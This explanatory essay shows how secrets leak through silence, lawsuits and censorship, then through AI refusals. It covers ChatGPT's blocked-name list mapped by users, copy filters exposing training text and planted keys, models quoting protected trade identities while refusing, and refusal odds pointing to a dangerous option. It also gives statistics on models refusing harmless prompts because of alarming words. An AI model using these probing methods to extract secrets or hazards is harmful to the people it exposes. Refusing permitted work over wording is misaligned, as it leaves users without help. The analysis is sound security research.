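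These calculations depend on listeners drawing the right conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people do so in laboratory games. Senders tended to withhold unfavourable information, and receivers weren't suspicious enough of those who did. An expert may therefore infer a secret from silence when most of the public would not.

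### The missing fission papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was one of the experts who noticed a silence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and they published a short report in the American journal *Physical Review*. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh early in 1942 to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found that the journals no longer carried papers on fission, even from the leading researchers. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

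The inference was strong because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. A review by the physicist Louis Turner covered nearly 100 papers from the first year after the discovery. Preparation for war could hardly explain such a complete halt in publication on the most exciting subject in physics, though Flyorov had to consider that physicists might have left fission for radar and other military work. A general shortage of physicists would have reduced publication in many subjects.

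American physicists had arranged the silence themselves. From 1940 a committee under Gregory Breit asked journals to hold back papers that might help a weapons project. This kept their contents, including early results on plutonium that were published only after the war, from Germany and the Soviet Union. Pooling would have required journals to keep publishing enough harmless work on fission to hide the gap, at some risk of helping a rival.

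Flyorov could infer from the gap only that a programme probably existed. He already believed that a bomb might be possible, and the absence of papers couldn't show him how to build one. The gap's effect on Soviet policy is also hard to isolate, because Stalin's government had better evidence from elsewhere. Soviet spies had sent Moscow information about British bomb research in the autumn of 1941, months before Flyorov's letter, and in September 1942 the government ordered work on uranium to resume. His discovery does show that an outsider could detect the secret from public journals.

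### Objecting to a correct guess

A government's objection to a story can reveal more than silence would if the objection singles out one version. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced it together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check a draft for accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against publication.

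Before the government went to court, Morland's article was an amateur's guess. Other writers without clearance had published different accounts, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which were right. To stop publication, the government had to convince a judge that Morland's account would do serious harm, for instance by helping another country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. That argument makes little sense if the account is wrong. In April, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's statements in court had in effect confirmed that Morland's description was substantially correct.

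Suppose one in ten amateur accounts of a secret is correct, and the government sues over every correct account but only 5 percent of the wrong ones. A lawsuit then raises the chance that an account is correct from 10 percent to about 69 percent. The government could hardly prevent this by pooling, which would mean suing over correct and wrong accounts alike, because it would have to ask judges to suppress articles it knew to be harmless, and each judge would want evidence of the danger.

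The lawsuit only partly confirmed Morland's article. Officials had reason to be cautious about any detailed article on the subject, and an account can be right in some parts and wrong in others. Morland published corrections after the case. The injunction held for only six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue.

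Whenever officials check individual claims, their objections can reveal a secret. An agency that keeps a secret list of sensitive subjects has the same problem, because it reveals an entry each time it enforces the list.

### When suppression attracts attention

Suppression can also backfire without confirming anything, by drawing attention to what it is meant to hide. In the best-known example, the singer Barbra Streisand sued Kenneth Adelman for $50 million in 2003 because one of his photographs of the California coast, taken from a helicopter to document erosion, showed her house. The blog Techdirt coined the term "Streisand effect" in 2005, after the case.

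Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023) quotes the figures from Adelman's court filing. In the three and a half months before Adelman received the complaint, people downloaded the picture only six times, and two of those downloads were by Streisand's own lawyers. The site's roughly 12,000 photographs had 14,418 downloads in the same period, an average of just over one each, so the picture was slightly more popular than most but still almost unknown. After the news broke, it drew 420,000 clicks according to the ABA Journal (2018), or nearly half a million views according to Techdirt. The increase was clearly enormous, but dividing the later figures by the earlier one would exaggerate it, because the earlier figure counts downloads and the later ones count clicks or views.

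Techdirt reports that Streisand's lawyers tried to keep the lawsuit secret by filing it under seal, but made a mistake that led to the publicity. The court later dismissed the case, and Streisand had to pay $155,567 towards Adelman's legal costs.

A single famous lawsuit can't show how often suppression backfires, because people hear about the attempts that fail in public but not about pictures taken down after a private letter from a lawyer. Censorship that affects millions of people at once provides better evidence.

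China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. Until then, people in mainland China could use it freely. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the average number of people posting each day fell 47 percent, from 6,368 to 3,376. The block didn't produce a Streisand effect, since it reduced the use of Instagram.

But the 53 percent who remained needed a virtual private network (VPN) to get around the block by routing their connections through another country. The app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. A rough estimate is that 8 to 16 million people got around the block to keep using Instagram.

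A VPN also gives access to every other blocked site. On the day of the block, the rate of new Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600 percent, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose by about 160,000. The pages that gained readers included those on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and the websites China blocks. Through this "gateway effect", people who wanted to keep sharing photographs gained access to political material they hadn't been looking for.

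The block explains the surge in new Twitter accounts better than the protests do. The surge came on the day of the block, not when the protests began, and Hong Kong, where Instagram remained available, had no similar surge. Most of the accounts that new users followed first belonged to entertainers and athletes. The Wikipedia figures are less certain because they include Chinese-speaking readers worldwide.

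### Why quiet suppression often works

Before the Instagram block, China's firewall had kept most people away from foreign sites for years. Twitter had been blocked since 2009. Although VPNs weren't hard to obtain, about 0.026 percent of internet users in mainland China posted on Twitter each day in 2014, compared with 1.7 percent in Hong Kong. Some of the gap may reflect the popularity of Chinese alternatives such as Weibo, which benefited from the absence of foreign competitors.

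Censors can also make information inconvenient to reach without blocking it. The Open Technology Fund describes how the Chinese government slows websites down, hides search results and removes individual posts. People can still find the material, but these small obstacles greatly reduce how many do. A user may blame a slow page on the connection, which gives the censor an innocent explanation like the one Dye's uninformed sellers provide. Instagram's users, by contrast, knew at once that they had lost something they used every day.

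Even free access may not undo the effect. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching the uncensored internet. The students looked for politically sensitive news only after the researchers had encouraged them for a while, and many then kept reading it. The censorship had worked partly because the students didn't know what they were missing and saw little reason to find out.

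A crisis can give people a reason to evade censorship even when nothing new is blocked. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (2020) that people who evaded censorship to follow the pandemic also came across unrelated sensitive political information.

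## What have the refusals of AI systems already given away?

Outsiders have already used refusals to uncover three kinds of secrets held by AI systems: lists of blocked names, text in their training data, and confidential values in the documents they process. These secrets are specific to a particular system, unlike dangerous knowledge about the world, which raises different problems.

### The names ChatGPT couldn't say

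At the end of November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it couldn't say the name "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it would start an answer, erase it and display "I'm unable to produce a response". People on Reddit and other social media tried more names and shared the ones that caused the same error. Within days they had a list of six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

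Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the error to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it. The names caused no error in the API, OpenAI's interface for software developers, so the underlying models could produce the names and only the consumer product blocked them.

The list was easy to assemble because the filter worked as an oracle, a system whose yes-or-no responses let an outsider test guesses one by one. A blocked name consistently caused the error and other names almost never did, so one attempt was enough to test a guess. An error revealed far more than a normal reply because errors were so rare. The error also looked nothing like ChatGPT's ordinary refusals. If ChatGPT had instead given the reply it gives about people it has no information on, users would have found it harder to tell a blocked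 name from an obscure one, although a law professor as prominent as Turley would still have stood out.

For more than a year, few people noticed the filter, although Ars Technica had found in mid-2023 that "Brian Hood" caused the error, as had a Techdirt reader.

### Why those six?

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had claimed Hood, an Australian mayor, was among those found guilty in a bribery case. Hood's lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and had never been charged. Hood threatened to sue, and according to Ars Technica, OpenAI settled in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. The block on his name appeared at about the same time.

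The reasons for the other names are less certain. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. He didn't sue, and says OpenAI never contacted him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the European Union's "right to be forgotten" to delete personal data from ChatGPT. Techdirt found no similar history for Zittrain, who studies internet governance at Harvard, or for Faber, a television journalist.

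"David Mayer" attracted the most speculation because many people have that name. Some users thought it referred to David de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. Others suggested a historian, who died in 2023, whom officials had once confused with a Chechen terrorist using the name as an alias. Rothschild told *The Guardian* that he had made no request to OpenAI, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name".

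At least three of the six people had publicly objected to how ChatGPT handled information about them. Very few people have done so, which makes a coincidence unlikely. But an objection wasn't enough to get someone onto the list. Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and got no error. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* tested whether the list was connected to *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cited work by both Turley and Zittrain. The names of other writers in the lawsuit caused no error. Users could learn little about who else was on the list from names that caused no error, but some of these names helped them rule out explanations for it.

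Techdirt dismissed the proposed reasons as speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments there that the filter was known to date from the settlement with Hood. That is good evidence about Hood's name, but it is still an inference that the same explanation applies to the other names.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* argued that OpenAI had indirectly confirmed a right-to-be-forgotten request, because the company admitted to having a tool that hides names but wouldn't say whether such a request was involved. As with a Glomar response, this reasoning works only if OpenAI would have said so if there had been no request.

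OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days of its discovery, but the other five names still caused errors when Ars Technica published its list. Turley wrote in a column on 16 December that his name was still blocked. By then, news reports explaining the filter had repeated the false claims about Hood and Turley, while making clear that they were untrue. Ars Technica pointed out that publicity also made the filter open to abuse, because anyone could put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page.

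### How a filter against copying reveals the training text

The name filter exposed a handful of entries. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a filter that compares a model's output with its entire training data can expose far more. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and some of those passages may be private. Some developers therefore add a filter that blocks exact copies. In its ideal form, the filter checks each new piece of text and replaces any piece that would complete a passage of a certain length from the training data.

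If a system with this filter ever produces a passage of that length, the passage can't have been in the training data. A failure to produce it is ambiguous, because either the filter blocked it or the model would have written something else anyway. Suppose there is an even chance that the passage was in the training data, and write e for the probability that the model fails to write it when it wasn't. After a failure, the probability that it was in the training data is

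1 / (1 + e).

This is 67 percent with e = 0.5 and 99 percent with e = 0.01, so a failure reveals more when an outsider can more reliably get the model to write a chosen passage.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that they could make e very small with capable models. If users can switch the filter off, they can see what the model would have written without it. If the filter is ideal, a difference between the filtered and unfiltered outputs proves that it blocked the passage.

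GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on code that programmers had added over several years to tqdm, a popular open-source project. The filter blocked some of the code from before October 2021 but none of the later code. They concluded that GitHub had probably last collected training data in October 2021, which is also the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time. They didn't know exactly how the filter worked, and it seemed to block near matches as well as exact ones, so a single block is weaker evidence that the code was in the training data. The change over time was still clear. The test exposed no private data because the code was already public.

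Debenedetti and colleagues simulated how much a filter could reveal if its data were private. They placed a filter around GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's data. The models had never seen these keys. From the filter's behaviour, the researchers could tell with over 99.9 percent accuracy whether a possible next piece of a key was correct, and they recovered about 90 percent of the keys in full. The success rate was almost the same for a model with 125 million parameters as for one with 2.7 billion. The method needed well over 300,000 queries on average, so limiting queries would make it much harder to use.

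Applying differential privacy only to training doesn't fix this. It limits what the model can reveal, but the filter still compares every output with the original text.

Filters that act before training cause a related problem. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, so the presence of one record can determine whether others stay in. In one test, Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of a single image, removed duplicates, and then trained a model with differential privacy. The training method guaranteed that one record could change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from rare exceptions. For the whole system, including the removal of duplicates, the factor was at least about 1,800. The researchers still advise developers to remove duplicates, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated text, but they recommend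 calculating the privacy guarantee for the whole system rather than the model alone.

### When a rejection reveals someone else's query

A filter can also reveal what other people have sent to a system. Some attackers try to fool an image classifier by submitting many slightly different versions of one picture. One defence stores a fingerprint of every image users submit and rejects new images that closely resemble an earlier one. A user whose picture is rejected the first time they submit it can infer that somebody else has probably submitted it already.

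Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 1,000 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't. The rejections identified every submitted image, with no false positives. If the images were medical scans, a rejection could reveal that a particular patient's scan had gone through the system.

The defence could keep a separate history for each user, but an attacker could then spread the queries over several accounts. A shared history is safer for a query auditor, but here the queries themselves are private, so sharing the history creates the leak.

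### Refusals that quote the secret

In the cases described so far, a separate filter caused the leak. More recent experiments show that a language model's own refusals can also give secrets away. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied AI agents that handle trade documents for companies. Their test document was a certificate of origin, which contains public facts such as the country of origin, commercial figures such as the declared value, and the identities of the exporter, producer and recipient. The companies' agreement required the identities to stay hidden.

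In one experiment, Lee and Lee gave each model the whole certificate and an instruction to protect the identities. They tested nine configurations, including recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI and one small open-weight model. Each configuration attempted 20 adversarial tasks five times, for a total of 900 trials. They excluded five trials because a model other than the one they had requested answered.

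In 52 of the remaining 895 trials, the final answer contained a protected value. The model complied with the request in 25 of these, but in the other 27 it quoted the value while refusing, as in the hypothetical reply "I can't confirm that the exporter is Northfield Textiles". A safety test that counts every refusal as a success would have missed more than half of the leaks.

Lee and Lee treat this experiment as secondary evidence. The leaks came mainly from a few configurations, and three of the nine never leaked. The configurations differed in how they received instructions and which tools they had, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Every model had already seen the value, so a trial without a leak shows only that the model didn't repeat it. The first version of the paper reported 39 leaks in 900 trials, 24 of them refusals. Lee and Lee repeated the tests after finding that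 the software had added unrelated information, such as an account's e-mail address, to some of them. The numbers changed, but refusals made up more than half of the leaks both times.

A refusal can also confirm a secret without stating it. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) observed in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that a model confirms which item matches its secret when it withholds only that item.

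### Would it have helped to keep the secret from the model?

The right defence depends on whether the leak comes from the wording of a refusal or from the decision to refuse. A standard refusal message with no details would have prevented the 27 leaks in which the model quoted the value. It wouldn't have hidden ChatGPT's blocked names, because the error message was already the same for every name, and its appearance was enough to reveal that a name was blocked.

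Keeping the secret out of the model's reach prevents both kinds of leak, but only if no other part of the system reveals it.

| Secret | What revealed it | Would keeping it from the model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Names on ChatGPT's list | The decision to block | No, because the filter held the list |
| Training text | The decision to block | No, because the filter held a copy |
| Other users' images | The decision to reject | No, because the detector kept a record |
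| Identities in a certificate | The wording of the refusal | Yes |
| An item that matches a secret | The decision to withhold it | Yes |

The GPT-Neo simulation is the clearest case in which it didn't help, because the filter revealed keys that the models had never seen. To protect training text, a developer would also have to keep the most sensitive material out of the filter's data, for example by removing private keys before training.

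For confidential documents, Lee and Lee tested a gateway that removes the protected fields before the model receives the certificate. In a test without models, the identities got through in all 105 cases when the only protection was an instruction, and in none when the gateway removed them. In a second test with the nine configurations, models that had only the instruction leaked an identity in 56 of 219 adversarial trials and 5 of 220 ordinary ones. The small open-weight model, which ran three times as many trials as any other, produced 47 of the 56. With the gateway, the models leaked no identities and still completed 219 of the 220 ordinary tasks. The gateway removes the identities from every certificate, whatever they are, so a missing identity reveals nothing about the person.

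However, the gateway only works on fields it can recognise. Lee and Lee also prepared cases in which the protected value appeared elsewhere, such as in a free-text remark or an attached scan. The value reached the model in all seven cases that their test could score. They didn't measure how often real trade documents contain protected values in such places.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of a model's instructions and filtering its output. An output filter that searched replies for the exporter's name could catch some of the values the gateway missed. But if it blocked only the real name, a user who got the model to write down guesses would learn the correct one by seeing which was blocked, as with the names on ChatGPT's list.

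## Can refusals, warnings and partial answers show which option is dangerous?

A refusal can also point to a fact about the world, such as which of several options would work for a harmful purpose. A developer can remove an exporter's name from a certificate but can't remove a fact of nature, which other people may already know. The questioner starts with a list of candidates without knowing which one works, just as a questioner in query auditing starts with the data sets that are consistent with the answers so far.

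A database auditor can look up the true value, but a language model may have learned the fact wrongly or not at all, so its refusals can reflect only what it has learned. No one has an exact statement of when the model refuses, because that behaviour comes from training. The developer and the questioner both have to estimate it by watching what the model does.

### One dangerous option among sixteen

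Suppose a questioner has sixteen unlabelled options and knows that exactly one is dangerous. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of being the dangerous one, or 6.25 percent. The questioner asks the model about one option, and the model refuses. If it refuses 90 percent of the time on the dangerous option and 10 percent of the time on any other, Bayes' rule gives

(0.9 × 1/16) / (0.9 × 1/16 + 0.1 × 15/16) = 0.375.

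One refusal has raised the chance that the option is the dangerous one from 6.25 to 37.5 percent. The odds start at 1 to 15, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the first makes them 9 to 15. A second, independent refusal on the same option makes them 81 to 15, or about 84 percent. If the model had answered the first question, the chance would have fallen to 0.7 percent.

Answers about the other options also help the questioner. If the questioner asks once about each of the sixteen and the model refuses only one, that option has an 84 percent chance of being dangerous. If the model refuses two, each has a 46 percent chance. On average the model would refuse 2.4 of the sixteen, so the questioner would usually have a short list of candidates.

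If the model refuses at the same rate on all sixteen options, a refusal multiplies the odds by 1 and the chance stays at 6.25 percent. If it refuses 99 percent of the time on the dangerous option and 90 percent of the time on the others, one refusal raises the chance only to 6.8 percent, even though this model refuses far more often than the one in the example.

### Why asking again adds little

The figure of 84 percent holds only if the two refusals are independent, which they rarely are. If the model refused a harmless option because of its name, it will probably refuse it again for the same reason. Suppose that 80 percent of the time the second decision repeats the first, and that otherwise the model makes a new decision at the original rates. After one refusal, the chance of another is 98 percent for the dangerous option and 82 percent for a harmless one. The second refusal therefore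 raises the chance that the option is dangerous from 37.5 percent to only about 42 percent.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often models change their decisions. Larsen gave four small open-weight models each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, made the same decision in all 20 runs on 68 percent of the prompts.

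The changes were concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. By that measure, 89 percent of the requests involving copyright were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Another language model labelled the responses, so some of the apparent changes are labelling errors.

Repeating the question filters out accidental refusals, as it did with the auditor that issued random denials. But the model may also refuse some harmless options every time for some lasting reason, and repetition can't distinguish those from the dangerous option.

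### Warnings and gaps

Models also answer with warnings, and a warning's strength can carry information that a plain refusal lacks. Suppose a model always answers questions about the sixteen options but adds warnings at these hypothetical rates:

| Response | If the option is dangerous | If it is harmless | Chance that it is dangerous, given the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 60% | 5% | 44% |
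| Mild warning | 30% | 25% | 7% |
| No warning | 10% | 70% | 0.9% |

A questioner who noted only whether there was a warning would put the chance at 17 percent, whether the warning was mild or strong. One who also noted its strength would learn that a strong warning is serious evidence and a mild one is almost worthless.

A choice between answering and refusing can carry at most one bit of information, and a response with four equally likely forms can carry two. Identifying one option out of sixteen takes four bits. A single reply can carry all four if the model reliably withholds only the dangerous option and discusses the other fifteen.

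Real refusals vary. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified the responses of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. About 4 percent of responses partly complied. Among the refusals, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited the model's rules and 1 percent cited inability. Of all refusals, 39 percent offered a safer alternative. The style also depended on the kind of harm, and the 14 categories of harm fell into five clusters. Refusals about self-harm were the most sympathetic, and those about sex and violence were the most explicit.

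The style of a refusal is therefore some evidence of how the model classified the request. But a questioner usually knows the subject of their own question and would need a comparison of options within that subject, which Li and colleagues didn't make. Much of the variation is also between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent. Styles also change over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4 percent or less. A questioner would have to relearn what an apology or a warning means for each new model.

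The omissions in a partial answer can reveal which information the model, or whoever trained it, treated as sensitive. Suppose a process has eight steps, one of them sensitive, and the questioner knows all eight but not which one is sensitive. The model leaves out the sensitive step 80 percent of the time and, for brevity, each ordinary step 20 percent of the time. If exactly one step is missing from the model's description, the chance that it is the sensitive one rises from 12.5 percent to about 70 percent.

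The gap is much less useful to someone who doesn't know the missing step. It shows only where the step belongs, and a reader who has never seen a complete description may not notice that anything is missing.

Safety tests that record only success or failure miss partial answers. In *Measuring the LEAK*, Staples, Cook and Hakak (2026) proposed a measure that divides a harmful goal into components and scores how much of each one a response exposes. When language models did the scoring, they distinguished components that should rate high from those that should rate low with 80 to 98 percent accuracy. The measure counts only what a response reveals, but a tester could use the same breakdown to check whether a model consistently leaves out the same component.

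### Does the theory of leakage count refusals?

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, and most research on misuse studies this kind. An inferential adversary tries to become more confident in the answer to a harmful question by combining what many responses imply, even if none of those responses is forbidden.

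Write q for the harmful question and h for the history of queries and responses. The inferential adversary's score is the sum, over every answer a that would count as harmful knowledge, of

P(a given h and q) × log [P(a given h and q) / P(a given q)].

When only one answer is correct, as in a multiple-choice test, the sum has a single term. The logarithm measures how much the adversary's belief in that answer has grown. Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the final belief because a rise from 10 to 90 percent is more dangerous than a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, although both are ninefold.

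This definition counts a refusal as an informative output because the history includes every response, including refusals. In the example with sixteen options, one refusal on the dangerous option scores 0.375 × log2(6), or about 0.97 bits. A second, independent refusal raises the score to about 3.2 bits. If the model refuses on all sixteen alike, the score is zero. The safety guarantee that Glukhov and colleagues propose limits the expected score over all the responses a system might give, so it covers refusals too. They also prove that any system meeting this limit must restrict how much ordinary users can learn from it.

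Their experiments did not use refusals as evidence. The adversary was a language model that could send up to six queries to a larger one and then had to answer a multiple-choice question. If a safety filter blocked a query, the adversary received nothing, and the program extracted information only from responses that weren't empty. An adversary that also learned from the blocks might have done better, but probably not by much, because there were few blocks. In an earlier version of the paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), the filters flagged an average of at most 0.34 queries or responses per attempt.

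The earlier version also contains a theorem that assumes an empty reply leaks nothing. The theorem concerns a defence that returns an empty reply at random, with the same probability whatever answer the model has drafted. The assumption holds for that defence, for the same reason that a coin-tossing auditor reveals nothing. It would fail if the model itself also returned empty replies, and did so more often on the dangerous option.

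### When would the leak matter?

For refusals to help someone do harm, four conditions have to hold:

- The model knows which option is dangerous.
- Its refusals follow that knowledge.
- The questioner can list the candidates.
- Open sources don't already settle the matter.

If the model's knowledge is unreliable, its refusals are too. Suppose the model has a 50 percent chance of identifying the dangerous option correctly, and otherwise picks one of the sixteen options at random to treat as dangerous. One refusal then raises the chance that an option is dangerous to about 22 percent, compared with 37.5 percent when the model is always right.

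Frequent refusals don't show that a model lacks knowledge. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, compared how often models refused with how harmful their answers were. The two ordinary chat models that refused most often, o3 at 82 percent and Grok-4.1-Fast at 81 percent, also gave the most harmful answers. Another language model scored the harm, and a high score doesn't prove that every detail of an answer was correct.

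A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, point out that such replies look much like safety refusals. They compared the two in six models, using 213 sets of matched questions. Both kinds of refusal shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction. They differed mainly in the models' later layers. An outsider who sees only the text can easily mistake ignorance for caution. This makes a refusal less revealing, just as silence from Dye's car sellers reveals less when some of them have no certificate.

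A refusal can only help questioners choose from a list they already have. Many people who couldn't answer the harmful question couldn't name sixteen plausible candidates either. People who could name them may have enough expertise to test them or find the answer in the literature. The leak matters most to people in between, who can draw up the list but would find it slow, expensive or dangerous to test every item. If their list omits the right option, the refusals can only mislead them.

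How much a refusal reveals depends on what the questioner already knows from open sources. If a textbook names the dangerous option, the questioner is already close to 100 percent sure of it, and a refusal adds almost nothing. The score used by Glukhov and colleagues accounts for this because it compares the questioner's belief before and after the exchange.

### Do refusals separate true claims from false ones?

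No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether refusals separate true hazardous claims from false ones. A direct test would give a model pairs of claims that sound equally alarming, one true and one false, and compare how often it refuses each. Without such a test, nobody knows how close real models come to the 90 and 10 percent in the example.

The closest measurement comes from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which contains 47 biology research tasks, each written in three versions with a harmless, a borderline and a high-risk subject. The researchers gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. They used Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, to measure how well each model told the versions apart. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, close to the J of 0.8 in the example with sixteen options.

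J doesn't determine how much one refusal reveals. A model with a J of 0.787 might refuse all the risky prompts and 21.3 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, one refusal would raise the chance that an option is the dangerous one from 6.25 to 24 percent. If the model instead refused 80 percent of the risky prompts and 1.3 percent of the harmless ones, the chance would rise to 80 percent.

Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent on identical prompts. A model that refuses 94.6 percent of these prompts must refuse at least 84 percent of the harmless third, so a refusal from it is weak evidence of risk. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the prompt versions apart but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than that of earlier Claude Opus models, although it was no better at detecting the high-risk prompts. The lower J would make it a worse research assistant,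 but users would also learn less from its refusals about which prompts are dangerous.

Nine of 18 leading models often hedged on the high-risk versions while still giving some help. Anyone who counted only outright refusals would miss this, as would a questioner who ignored warnings and gaps in the answers.

These results don't show that refusals reveal dangerous facts. Weidener and colleagues assigned the risk levels from public databases and official lists, so anyone could have looked up which version was riskier. A model can do well on this test by recognising the name of a regulated subject, without knowing whether any particular claim about it is true.

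### Refusals that follow wording

Many refusals depend on how a question is worded. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports a harmless case in which researchers used several wordings to ask a model for recommendations of local businesses and professionals. The model never refused a request for a list, but it refused 64 to 84 percent of questions about doctors and nursing homes that asked for advice or mentioned trust.

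The most detailed evidence comes from *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models. Adding one alarming but unrelated word to 130 prompts that all eight had answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, replacing one word with a synonym not associated with harm lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that had little influence changed them by at most 2 points.

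The models didn't simply misread the prompts. Zhang and colleagues asked one model, in a separate conversation, which word had got into the prompt by accident. Even on prompts where the model named the right word more than 90 percent of the time, adding that word raised the refusal rate by 19 to 33 percentage points.

Training can create this sensitivity. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 harmful queries paired with responses that explained the problem. In each version of the training set, about 51 queries contained a chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot", and only the responses to those queries included an explicit refusal. The trained models complied less often with harmless queries containing that word, but their compliance with other queries hardly changed.

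Even when two questions are nearly identical, a model may refuse only one of them for reasons unrelated to danger. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused to estimate Kamala Harris's poll ratings but not Donald Trump's. The researchers suspected that safeguards against election misinformation caused the refusals.

Misleading names make refusals weaker evidence of which of the sixteen options is dangerous. If three of the fifteen harmless options have alarming names and the model refuses those 90 percent of the time too, one refusal raises the chance that an option is dangerous to only 19 percent, instead of 37.5 percent. If the dangerous option also has a bland name and the model refuses it only 10 percent of the time, it will account for just 2.5 percent of refusals, so a questioner who trusted them would almost always pick a harmless option.

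Comparing several models may not correct the error. Zhang and colleagues ranked tens of thousands of words by how strongly they pushed each of eight models towards refusing. The rankings differed considerably, but 60 words were in the top 1 percent for all eight. If a harmless option's name contains one of those words, all eight models may refuse it because of that word.

The eight models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger models' refusals may depend less on single words. There is also evidence that harm matters more than wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that one model refused 59 percent of harmful requests in plain wording and only 12 percent of harmless requests in alarming wording. At those rates, even if the dangerous option had a bland name and the other fifteen had alarming ones, one refusal would raise the chance that the refused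 option is the dangerous one from 6.25 to about 25 percent.

But that comparison is between requests with different purposes. A questioner who asks about sixteen options in turn, to find the one that would work for a harmful purpose, has the same purpose every time, and the true answer is "yes" for only one of them. A model that recognises the purpose has grounds to refuse all sixteen questions, and its refusals then reveal nothing about which option works. Refusals leak the answer only if the model ignores the purpose and treats the true candidate differently from the false ones.

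## Can outsiders map a safety filter from what it blocks?

An outsider can learn the boundary between what a filter blocks and what it allows by sending it requests and recording the results. Each result is what machine learning researchers call a "labelled example", an item that comes with its correct category. ChatGPT's users compiled their list of blocked names this way. The number of labelled examples an outsider needs depends on the kind of rule the filter applies.

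Suppose a filter blocks every value at or above a hidden threshold, which is one of 1,024 ordered values. An outsider can find the threshold in ten tests by halving the remaining range each time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Doubling the number of values adds only one more test. The same method can find a database's secret minimum group size.

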